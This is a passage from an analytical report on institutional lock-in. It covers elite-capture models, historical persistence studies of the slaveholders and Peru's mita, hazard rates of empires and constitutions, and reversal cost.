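Suppose the vote gives the workers 20 units of power and one unit of spending buys one unit. Suppose also that, without democracy, each landowner does best by spending 5, which gives the group a 70 per cent chance of winning. With democracy, each spends 5 + 20/10 = 7.

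| | Non-democracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each landowner | 5 | 7 |
| Power of the ten landowners | 50 | 70 |
| Workers' power from the vote | 0 | 20 |
| Power the workers need from organising to win | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Landowners' chance of winning | 70% | 70% |

### When democracy changes nothing

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The country moves between democracy and non-democracy, but repression is equally likely in both. Repression can still end, because landowners with a 70 per cent chance of winning each year have only about a 3 per cent chance of winning ten years in a row. Neither their rule nor the labour law is locked in, but over a long period repression will be in force about 70 per cent of the time, however often the constitution changes.

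Democracy is also more wasteful in this example, because the landowners together spend 20 more a year to keep the same chance of winning, and the workers are no better off. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that such spending may help explain why many democracies have had disappointing economic growth.

Invariance depends on strong assumptions. Money and threats have to work as well in a democracy as in a nondemocracy, so that φ is the same in both. If a secret ballot or an honest police force makes them less effective, the landowners win less often in a democracy, and democracy becomes more likely to last. Each extra unit of power must also cost the landowners the same as the one before. If it costs more, perhaps because the cheapest politicians have already sold their votes, the landowners regain only part of the power they lost. The vote has to add a fixed amount to the workers' power, and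 repression has to be profitable enough to justify the landowners' spending.

In the model, reforms that give the workers a bigger advantage in democracy also make the landowners win more often, within limits, because the landowners lose more under democracy and so try harder to end it. The effect is tiny in the example. If landowners value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, doubling the power of the vote from 20 to 40 raises the value of winning to each landowner from about 362 to about 364.

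A much larger advantage can have the opposite effect. Suppose that even in the workers' worst year, bad luck reduces their power by no more than 60 units. If the vote gives them more than 60, they will win every year unless the landowners spend heavily. One landowner spending a little achieves nothing. If the landowners all give up, democracy lasts forever. But each might find it worth spending heavily if he expected the others to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that whether democracy becomes permanent may depend on expectations. Two countries with the same laws, wealth and voters could then have different futures because the landowners in only one of them expect each other to keep spending.

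### Captured democracy

In the model so far, landowners who win can change wages and abolish elections at the same time. In reality it is usually easier to weaken a labour law than to overthrow a government. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore extend the model so that changing the political system takes more power than changing the labour market.

Suppose the landowners need 30 more units of power than the workers to end democracy. In a year when the landowners have 75 units and the workers have 60, the landowners can hold down wages but can't end democracy. This may happen year after year. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result captured democracy, in which elections continue while the elite get the economic institutions they want.

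Repression is even more likely in a captured democracy than in a non-democracy. In a non-democracy, the workers need 30 extra units to change the system, so a little more spending by the landowners will rarely decide whether it survives. In a democracy, more spending helps the landowners hold down wages and gives them a better chance of ending elections, so they spend enough to win the contest over wages more often.

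In the model, workers still have a reason to want democracy, because whoever controls the political system at the start of the year also decides which public services to provide and, for example, whose neighbourhoods get them. The workers keep choosing democracy only if they value those services enough. The result also requires that spending works equally well in both systems and that high levels of worker organisation are less likely than low ones. If moderate levels were the most likely, democracy could still survive alongside repression, but repression might be no more common in a democracy than in a non-democracy.

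Someone who checked only whether elections were still taking place would wrongly conclude that the workers had kept their power. Looking only at wages might lead to the opposite mistake of thinking that democracy had already fallen.

Acemoglu and Robinson think reform is more likely to last if it also reduces what the elite can gain from power or how easily they can obtain it. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed a king, strengthened Parliament, and also led to the end of many trading monopolies and privileges. In the American South, the planters lost their slaves but kept most of their land, so they still had much to gain from cheap labour and the means to fight for it.

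### New rulers, old habits

The elite in the model are always the same people, but in *Political Parties* (1911) the sociologist Robert Michels described a pattern in which new people take over and end up ruling much as the old ones did. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which stood for equality but had come to be controlled by a small group of leaders. A large party needs full-time officials. They get to know its business better than the members do, they control its money and newspapers, and few of them want to go back to their old jobs. Michels thought a small group would come to control every large organisation, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

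Acemoglu and Robinson see a similar pattern in parts of Africa after independence and in some Latin American countries, including Bolivia and Mexico, where new elites took up the worst practices of the people they had replaced. Porfirio Díaz seized power in Mexico in 1876 after a revolt against the re-election of presidents, then won re-election repeatedly until a revolution drove him out in 1911.

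Acemoglu and Robinson leave a theory of both patterns to future research, but their model suggests one reason why new rulers behave like old ones. If revolutionaries replaced the ten landowners with ten generals, each general could gain 360 a year from labour repression, so the generals might find the same policy attractive even if they had hated the landowners.

Michels's "law" has exceptions. In the 1950s, the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied one, the American printers' union, where two parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Even where Michels was right that a few people end up ruling, no particular group's power is locked in. A party may replace ruling generals, and a family may later replace the party, while workers notice little difference.

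### Slaveholders' sons and grandsons

The planters are a good test of whether an elite can recover after losing much of its wealth at once. Just before the Civil War, about half of all Southern wealth was in enslaved people, although only 21 per cent of white households owned any. Emancipation wiped out this wealth, and nearly all owners received no compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, median wealth among white Southern households fell by 38 per cent, and wealth at the 90th percentile fell by 75 per cent.

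In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) used census records to follow about 200,000 household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They compared white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. They could identify only some slaveholders directly, so they relied mainly on surnames. For example, a Barksdale was more likely to own slaves than an equally rich Bentley.

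By 1870, rich households with slaveholding surnames had up to about 15 per cent less wealth than households without those surnames that had been equally rich. Many people with those surnames owned no slaves, so Ager and colleagues estimate that the gap between actual slaveholders and non-slaveholders was about 38 per cent. By 1900, the sons of households with slaveholding surnames had almost no gap left, although they would have been 5 to 8 per cent behind if they had inherited half of their households' loss. In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues conclude that the sons had "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

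The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. Two farmers in the same county therefore counted as equally rich even if one had fifty acres and the other five hundred. This could hide some lasting losses. But the same method detected the fathers' losses in 1870, so it can detect differences of this size.

Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited business talent explains the recovery, since slaveholders' sons also recovered in cities, where the comparison families were often merchants and manufacturers. They think family connections are a more likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially ones that had lost less, and historians have found that such ties helped planters' children move into textile mills, trade and lending.

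Such connections give a small group de facto power by helping its members act together. Ager and colleagues suggest that these connections may have helped former slaveholders lobby for laws that favoured landowners over tenants and made it harder for workers to move. But the study measures wealth, education and jobs, not who held office or got laws passed. Its comparison families were also rich white Southerners, so it can't show how much power planters kept over the people who worked for them.

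Other evidence in the paper suggests that the planters recovered less power than full invariance would imply. They wanted to keep gangs of workers on their plantations, but freed people refused. The planters had to accept sharecropping, under which a family farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. They also had to offer workers more than they had spent on feeding and housing slaves. In the main cotton states, the price of land had fallen by 60 per cent by 1870. Workers gained something from the legal end of slavery, even though slaveholding families regained their place among rich white Southerners.

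### Peru's mita

The mita, a forced-labour system in Peru that ended in 1812, may still affect people's lives there. From 1573, the Spanish government used it to make more than 200 Indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men at a time to work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica.

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared places on both sides of the boundary of the area that had to send men to the mines. She chose a stretch in southern Peru where the land was equally high on both sides and Spanish officials had set similar taxes just before the mita began. If the two sides were alike until the mita began in 1573, later differences may be due to it.

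In 2001, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less than those outside. The rate of stunted growth among children was also about 6 percentage points higher inside, in a region where 40 per cent of children were stunted.

Dell traces the difference to land ownership. The owners of large estates, called haciendas, competed with the mines for workers, so the Spanish government kept haciendas out of the mita districts and protected communal farming there. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than it would otherwise have had. After independence, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and many lost their land to fraud or violence. Outside the mita districts, estate owners had secure property and political connections, which they used to get roads built. Mita districts still have about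 30 metres less regional road per square kilometre than the comparison districts, and their farmers are less likely to sell any of their crops.

The mita's effects seem to have outlasted both the mita and the people who imposed it. Spain lost Peru in the 1820s, and a land reform that began in 1969 broke up the haciendas, but the roads remained. The gap in living standards can therefore persist even if no old rule or old elite is still in control.

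The lasting elite did not do the most harm here either. Landowners held local power for centuries outside the boundary, where people are now better off. Dell compares people who lived under landowners with people exposed to a government that took their labour and later failed to protect their land. She doesn't conclude that large estates are good for peasants. Small farmers with secure rights might have done better than either group.

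Some of the gap may instead come from migration. Men could escape the mita by leaving their communities, and if healthier or more skilled people were more likely to go, their descendants may have done better elsewhere. In *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru's mining mita*, Carpio and Guerrero (2016) found that mita districts have 47 per cent fewer surnames today, which they interpret as a trace of past migration. Dell also considered this explanation but didn't have the data to test how much it mattered.

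### Patterns that appear by chance

Studies that link old institutions to present-day places face a more general problem. Places near each other tend to be alike in things such as rainfall, income and religion. Two unrelated things that both vary gradually across a map will therefore often seem connected. A hundred neighbouring towns may also provide little more evidence than ten, because much of their information overlaps.

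The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed the danger by comparing pairs of artificial maps of random patterns. In a later version with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) gave 250 imaginary towns unrelated "historical" and "modern" values. A standard test that ignored location found a significant connection 38 per cent of the time, when it should have found one about 5 per cent of the time.

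In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 well-known studies for such trends and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 studies. After they controlled for trends across the map and for the similarity of neighbouring places, only two results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Dell's study was one of the 30. In the original analysis, a result this strong had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if the mita had no effect. When Conley and Kelly added a simple trend in longitude and latitude, that chance rose to about 1 in 3.

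Conley and Kelly say they aren't trying to disprove individual studies, and that an effect may be real even if the data can't show it clearly. Dell had already reported that her result for consumption stopped being statistically significant when she controlled for location more flexibly. The estimated gap stayed about the same size but became much less certain, partly because the household survey covered so few districts. She also warned, ten years before Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, that adding more controls doesn't always make an estimate more reliable. With as many controls as observations, a curve would fit the data perfectly and leave no differences to attribute to the mita, however large its true effect.

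Her evidence that the mita changed who owned land in the seventeenth century is fairly strong, and stronger than her evidence that it makes households a quarter poorer today. The shortage of haciendas in 1689 is large and clearly significant under all three of her main ways of controlling for location. The results for children's growth, which come from a census of school pupils in many more districts, hold up better than those for consumption.

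This criticism is less serious for the research on slaveholders, which compares families rather than places. When Ager and colleagues compared only families from the same county, they found much the same losses among the fathers and recovery among the sons.

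## How long: hazard rates and time horizons

The Tokugawa ruled for two and a half centuries, and some Florentine families have kept a small advantage for about six. Writers on lock-in talk about thousands or millions of years. One way to compare such different periods is to ask how likely an arrangement is to end in any given year.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. The survival function gives the chance that it lasts at least a certain time. If a dynasty has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent. When the hazard *h* is small and never changes, the chance of lasting *T* years is very nearly

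S(*T*) = exp(−*hT*)

where exp(−*x*) is 1 divided by 2.718 to the power *x*. The average life is 1/*h* years, and half of all such arrangements have ended after about 0.69/*h* years.

An average lifespan of 220 years therefore means a hazard of about 0.45 per cent a year and a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the hazard would have to be about 7 in 10 million a year, more than 6,000 times lower.

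Hazards from separate causes add up. Suppose a regime faces five hazards, such as invasion and revolt, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it in any year. The regime will last 200 years on average. If its rulers eliminated four of the hazards, it would last 1,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million would still be negligible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in their Forethought paper that an institution can be stable against some things but not others. Its values might, for example, be safe from everything except the decisions of a few people, and those decisions could be enough to keep it from lasting a million years.

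### Empires and states

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted 220 years on average, and that their lifespans roughly followed the curve a constant hazard would produce (reported in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*). Ciliberti (2025) repeated the analysis in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and their median lifespan was 210 years, close to the 207 that a constant hazard predicts. At that hazard, about six of the 168 should have lasted 1,000 years or more, and the five longest did.

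Ciliberti's data did not differ significantly from the curve in a standard statistical test (*p* = 0.71). Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove the hazard was constant. He also took the curve's average from the same data, which made the test easier to pass.

Under a constant hazard rate, an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. At Ciliberti's rate, an empire that had lasted 500 years would have a 71 per cent chance of lasting another century, the same as a new one. He attributes this to competition, because an old empire may be well organised but its neighbours keep adapting too.

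The reigns of individual rulers can follow the same pattern. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that for Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911, the chance of losing the throne stayed the same however long they had reigned, and half of all reigns ended within ten years. This is surprising because people become more likely to die as they age. The longest dynasties lasted about three centuries, and the office of emperor survived, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years.

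Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found by contrast that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), their main database covered 324 states that existed before 1800, and they found a similar pattern in a second database of 291 societies.

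States still age differently from people. A person's risk of death doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If it doubles every seven years, a person of 100 is about a thousand times as likely to die within the year as a person of 30. The risk to states stops rising, so a few can last far longer than average.

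Part of the early rise may come from how the researchers chose their states. The main database, which Kemp helped to build and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That rule would exclude many states that fell apart when their founder died, and so make young states look safer than they were. Ciliberti's list includes several empires that lasted only a few years, among them the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's kingdom in Palmyra. Kemp also left out Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived states on Ciliberti's list, as part of a group whose dates or statehood were unclear.

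What counts as an ending also varies. In Kemp's database, it can be a complete collapse, a coup that brings in a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire, after which consuls continued to take office for centuries. A hazard rate for states is therefore a poor guide to how long their values or institutions last.

Ciliberti disagrees with Scheffer and colleagues about young states, but neither found that a state becomes safer once it has survived for several centuries.

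Kemp mentions one contrary study, in which the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties followed a power law. Under a power law, a dynasty that has lasted 200 years is half as likely to fall next year as one that has lasted 100. But Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia had an upper limit of about 300 years, which is hard to reconcile with a falling hazard. Twenty-two dynasties are too few to establish whether the hazard falls with age.

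### Constitutions

The evidence of a falling hazard is better for written constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) recorded 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

Constitutions still in force complicate lifespan calculations because nobody knows yet how long they will last. Tunisia's 1959 constitution, for example, was 47 years old when the data ended. Leaving it out would exclude a long-lasting constitution, while recording its lifespan as 47 years would wrongly imply that it had ended. Statisticians call such a case censored and count it as having lasted at least 47 years. The constitution ended in 2011, and its successor was replaced in turn by a new constitution that the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6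 Out Now!* lists under 2022.

Elkins and colleagues estimated that half of constitutions end by the age of 18. If the hazard were constant, about 15 per cent would reach 50. They have given the actual share as both 19 and 25 per cent, so the hazard seems to fall somewhat with age. They are less certain about when it rises and falls. In 2007 they found peaks at around 10 and 35 years, but a passage from their book that appears in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) describes the hazard as peaking once, at 15, and then falling by about a quarter by the age of 50.

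A constitution might become safer with age because people grow attached to it and build their laws around it. But the average hazard can fall even if no constitution gets any safer, because the fragile ones tend to end sooner. Suppose 50 fragile constitutions each have a 10 per cent chance of ending every year, and 50 sturdy ones each have a 1 per cent chance. The average hazard is 5.5 per cent at first. After twenty years, about 6 fragile and 41 sturdy constitutions are left, and the average hazard has fallen to about 2.2 per cent.

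The same sorting should have lowered the average hazard among the states that Scheffer and his colleagues studied. If the rise they found is real, some states must have become more fragile by enough to outweigh the sorting.

Past hazard rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War but only 12 years since. A constitution that survives may also have changed so much that little more than its name remains. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend.

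### How much the shape matters

Elkins and colleagues used a formula called the Weibull model, which can describe a falling, constant or rising hazard. If half of a group of arrangements survive *m* years, the share that survives *T* years is

S(*T*) = 0.5 to the power (*T*/*m*)^*k*

The hazard falls with age if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With *m* = 100 in every case, the results soon diverge.

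| Years | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.5) | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Rising hazard (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| 500 | 21% | 3% | 0.000003% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

After only a century, an observer couldn't tell the three groups apart by counting survivors. A falling hazard makes a very large difference to survival over a thousand years, but in this example it still leaves practically no chance of lasting a million years. The hazard would have to fall much faster to leave a meaningful chance of that.

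### Lock-in escape velocity

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes leaders who use ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders' hazard rate would fall fast enough. He says they are very likely to survive each term but gives no figures.

Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each term they reach. The first ten terms add up to 10,230 years, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. With further terms, that chance shrinks towards zero. If the chance of failure instead halves each term, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25, their chance of survival levels off at about 90 per cent. The table compares both cases with an empire that has Ciliberti's constant hazard.

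| Terms completed | Years in total | 5% failure every term | Failure halves every term | Ciliberti's average empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 70 | 86% | 91% | 79% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% | 35% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 42% | 90% | Practically zero |

The leaders have some chance of lasting forever only if their chances of failure in each term add up to a finite total and no single term is certain to end in failure. If the chance of failure starts at 5 per cent and halves each term, the total is 10 per cent (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on). The chance of ever failing can't be more than that total, so the chance of never failing is at least 90 per cent. If the chance of failure stays at 5 per cent each term, the total grows without limit.

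Even if the chance that a lock-in ends falls every term, its chance of lasting forever can still be zero. Suppose the chance of ending is 1/20 in the first term, 1/21 in the second, 1/22 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* terms is then 19/(19 + *n*), which is 66 per cent after ten terms and 50 per cent after nineteen, and approaches zero as *n* grows.

For most purposes, though, it doesn't matter whether something lasts forever or just a very long time. Even with a 5 per cent chance of failure every term, the leaders would have about a 21 per cent chance of lasting more than 10 billion years, which is longer than the Sun has left.

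The demanding assumption is that the leaders cut their yearly risk of failure to a quarter with each new term. Each term is twice as long as the one before, so halving the yearly risk would only keep the chance of failure at 5 per cent per term. To halve that chance, they have to halve the yearly risk again. By the tenth term, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 50 million.

A small risk that the leaders could not reduce would eventually end their rule. If the leaders in the halving case also faced a fixed 1 in a million chance each year of losing power to something else, such as an outside rival, their chance of surviving seventeen terms would drop from 90 to about 24 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero in later terms.

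The record of past states gives no reason to expect the yearly risk to fall like this, and according to Scheffer and colleagues' evidence, it rose for two centuries. MacAskill replies that the causes of past instability may disappear. Rulers with advanced AI could foresee most natural disasters and avoid many mistakes, and once people had invented nearly everything they could, no new technology would upset the order. This is a reason to think the risk could fall a long way, but it doesn't show that the risk would keep falling to a quarter of its previous level with every term.

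Surviving the first ten years is also weak evidence that leaders have reached escape velocity, because an ordinary empire has a 97 per cent chance of doing so, slightly better than the leaders' chance. The difference becomes clear only over the following centuries, when it may be too late to act. In the halving case, about half of the total risk comes in the first decade. After 70 years, the leaders' chance of lasting forever is about 99 per cent. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely. He adds that the scope of control can also grow, since a group that at first secures only its own position may later fix particular laws.

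### Events that cancel an effect

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) uses a constant hazard rate to study how long the effects of an action last. Tarsney considers an objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. The objection is that these effects are so hard to predict that we should give more weight to the near future.

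Tarsney's example is an attempt to prevent human extinction within the next thousand years. Even if it works, a later event could cancel its effect. Humanity might die out anyway. Or, if humans had died out early, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation as good as ours, and from then on it would make no difference whether humanity had been saved. He calls these exogenous nullifying events and writes *r* for their annual rate.

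An effect in this sense can end long before the arrangement somebody created does. For example, if somebody introduces a reform that somebody else would have introduced a century later, the effect ends after a century, even if the reform lasts much longer.

In a simplified version of Tarsney's steady-state model, in which humanity stays roughly as it is now, a successful attempt is worth *v* units a year until some event nullifies its effect. If such events occur at a constant rate of *r* per year, the effect lasts 1/*r* years on average. If the attempt has a chance *p* of making the difference, its expected value is *pv*/*r*.

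This means there is no single length of time an effect must last to matter. Suppose a charity could either do 10,000 units of good now for certain or spend the money on a project with a one in a billion chance of securing a billion units a year. The project is worth 1 unit a year in expectation, so it is the better choice only if its effect would last more than 10,000 years on average, which requires *r* to be below 1 in 10,000. If the chance of success were a hundred times higher, the effect would only have to last more than 100 years on average.

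Tarsney's other model assumes that people eventually settle other star systems. If they spread outwards at a steady speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so the later years are worth far more than the early ones. If we ignore the delay before settlement begins, halving *r* makes the effect sixteen times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable in the steady-state model.

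The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that Tarsney kept *r* constant partly for simplicity and partly because he wanted assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. A constant *r* rules out anything like escape velocity, because an effect has the same chance of being cancelled in its millionth year as in its first. If leaders could keep lowering the hazard, his model would underestimate how long their influence lasts.

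Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and when we average over the possibilities, a very unlikely value can account for most of the expected duration. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that *r* is 1 in 1,000 but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10 million. The effect will then last about 101,000 years on average, and 99 per cent of that figure comes from the unlikely value. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, as it almost certainly is, the effect will last about 1,000 years on average.

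Tarsney's conclusions are mixed for much the same reason. He finds that longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. On some plausible views about the world, however, the case for longtermism depends mostly on those tiny probabilities, and a person who refuses to act on them may have no reason to prefer the longtermist choice.

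### Choosing a horizon

"Very likely to last" means little without a stated period. If the hazard is constant, an arrangement with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and only about 3 chances in 100,000 of lasting 10,000. The imaginary observer in 1640 gave the Tokugawa a 90 per cent chance of keeping the shogunate for a century but a 1 per cent chance of keeping it for 1,000 years, and so must have expected the hazard to rise.

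The relevant time horizon depends on the question. Somebody deciding whether to flee a dictatorship may need to know only about the next thirty years. MacAskill's persistent path-dependence requires an effect to last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life. If civilisation will last a billion years and a tenth of that counts as meaningful, an effect must have a hazard rate of about 7 in a billion per year to have an even chance of lasting long enough.

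Two people who judge lock-in over different periods may only seem to disagree. One may call a regime locked in because it will almost certainly last a century, while the other denies it because the regime will almost certainly be gone in ten thousand years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against directly combining estimates of catastrophe that cover different periods.

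Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a society's failure to recover from a collapse by a particular date does not prove that it never will. Suppose a ruined society has a 1 in 500 chance of recovering each year. It would probably still be in ruins after 300 years, but would almost certainly have recovered within 3,000. They say that calling a collapse permanent requires evidence of why the society would remain unable to recover, as well as evidence that it hasn't recovered yet.

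Long survival doesn't show that an arrangement is permanent. In 1970, Sweden had kept the same constitution for 161 years, and four years later it adopted a new one. If we know only that something has survived for 300 years, and its hazard is constant, we can rule out a hazard above about 1 per cent a year at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. A society would have an even chance of lasting a million years if its hazard were about 7 in 10 million a year, but it would have to survive for more than 4 million years before we could rule out a higher hazard in the same way. Any claim that an arrangement will last a million years must therefore rest on an explanation of what would stop people from changing it.

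## How hard to undo: reversal cost, hard and soft lock-in, and permanence in principle

Reversal cost is what it would take, in resources, coordination and risk, to undo an arrangement. People may leave an arrangement alone because its reversal cost is too high, but they may also keep one that would be easy to undo, so reversal cost is a poor guide to how long an arrangement will last. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left one day on a whim and keeps doing so for life. The reversal cost is zero, but they never have a reason to change sides.

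The Berlin Wall looked very hard to remove. East German guards shot people who tried to cross it, and a Western attack could have started a nuclear war. On 9 November 1989 a party official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told reporters that new travel rules took effect at once. Crowds went to the checkpoints, and the guards, who had no clear orders, let them through. Weeks of mass protest had already weakened the government, but nobody had planned to open the border that night.

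| | Ended soon | Lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to undo | Betamax's lead in home video, which lasted about two years | A lifelong hair parting |
| Costly to undo | The Third Reich, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years and which fell after 12 | The standard railway gauge, in use for nearly two centuries |

Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for home video recorders from 1975. Few households owned one yet, so when VHS machines with longer tapes arrived in 1977, new buyers chose those, and VHS was ahead within months.

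Reversal cost can also change while the arrangement stays the same. Suppose a factory's old machine costs 8 per item to run, and a new one would cost 5 per item to run and 4 per item to buy. The owner saves money by keeping the old machine, because switching would cost 9 in total. Once the old machine wears out, the owner has to buy a replacement anyway, so most of the reason for staying with the old design is gone.

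Some writers use "irreversible" to mean costly to reverse. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the word to any decision with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include military force and binding court rulings. A higher court or a legislature can undo many rulings at some cost, but deaths caused by military force are permanent.

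### Costly for whom?

The same change can be easy for some and nearly impossible for others. Tokugawa Japan banned foreign travel, and a fisherman who went abroad and came home risked execution. The government could lift the ban by decree, and did so in 1866.

Silva (2019) makes a similar point about US health care in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. A few volunteers with day jobs would need years of campaigning to reform it, while Congress and the president would only have to pass and sign a bill. The politicians might lose office, but Silva doesn't count that risk as a limit on what they can do. In this report, it is part of the reversal cost.

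Often many people want a change but have to act together to make it. Puffert notes that railways are reluctant to change their gauge unless their neighbours do, so they have to coordinate as well as pay to move the rails. Most railways in the American South used a five-foot gauge until 1886. Their managers then agreed on a date, and in about two days workers moved one rail three inches inward along more than 11,000 miles of track. A company that changed before the others would have cut itself off from its neighbours. Southwood observes in *The feasibility issue* that a group may be unable to act together even if every member could do her part.

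Sometimes only outsiders can undo a lock-in. German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and the Allied armies ended his regime the following year. After human extinction, nobody would be left to undo it.

The designers of an institution can also make it easy for some people to change and hard for everyone else. If only a popular vote could change a constitution, a majority could change it easily, but an ambitious general could not.

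### Was a better alternative known and feasible?

An outcome can have a high reversal cost even if nobody made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by whether people could have done better, and illustrate them with video recorders.

| Degree | What it means | What would have to be true of VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice is costly to leave, but no alternative would have been better | The two formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance |
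| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time | Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee |
| Third | People knew of a better alternative and could have reached it, but didn't | Most buyers preferred Betamax, but none of them knew that the others did too |

They reject this history and argue that buyers cared more about recording a whole film than about the size of the cassette. Sony wanted a paperback-sized cassette, while the makers of VHS chose a larger one that held more tape. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

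Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. It requires that somebody knew the alternative was better and that the benefit of reaching it exceeded the cost, including the cost of finding out what everyone wants and getting them to move together. Liebowitz and Margolis think real cases are rare because, as they argued against Arthur, anyone who knew of a large improvement could usually profit by arranging it. *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) recounts that claims about lock-in soon featured in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

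This is a sensible test of market failure, but an arrangement can be locked in without meeting it. People may be stuck with the arrangement because coordinating a change is too difficult.

The argument about profit is also weaker in politics. In the earlier example of ten landowners and 10,000 workers, ending labour repression would cost the landowners 3,600 units a year and gain the workers 4,600. If the workers paid the landowners 4,000 a year to stop, both groups would be better off. But the landowners could take the money and then bring repression back, and if they control the government, no court can hold them to the deal. A related difficulty, which Liebowitz and Margolis mention in a note citing the economist Oliver Williamson, is that people sometimes deliberately make a redistributive arrangement hard to change so that both sides will keep to a political bargain.

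Value lock-in raises a further problem, because the test depends on whether somebody knew the alternative was better. A zealot who has fixed his own beliefs may know all about a more tolerant society and still think it is worse.

### Hard and soft lock-in

Lock-in is soft if somebody inside the society could reverse the arrangement but the cost or difficulty makes this unlikely, and hard if nobody inside the society can reverse it. These are working labels with no settled source, and other writers divide the subject differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, distinguishes path dependence, which can make alternatives more expensive, from lock-in, which makes them effectively inaccessible. Under those definitions, soft lock-in would count only as path dependence.

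The closest parallel is in the philosophy of feasibility. Silva defends a distinction that Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith drew between hard and soft constraints on action. Hard constraints include the laws of logic and of nature. Soft constraints, which people can in principle overcome, include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances and other people's motivation. David Wiens objects that hard limits lie behind the soft ones, since the world has only so much money, technology and willingness to act. Silva replies that some economic limits are hard and others are soft, so the distinction still holds.

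Hard lock-in doesn't require a hard constraint in this sense. An unarmed population may have no way to overthrow a regime that has an automated army, even though no law of nature rules it out.

Whether people can undo a lock-in also depends on how much time they have. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it today, but she can learn. Similarly, people who can't remove a regime this year might be able to gather the means over the next twenty years. Their situation is hard lock-in only if they can't gather the means in that time either.

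### Physical, technical, political and motivational obstacles

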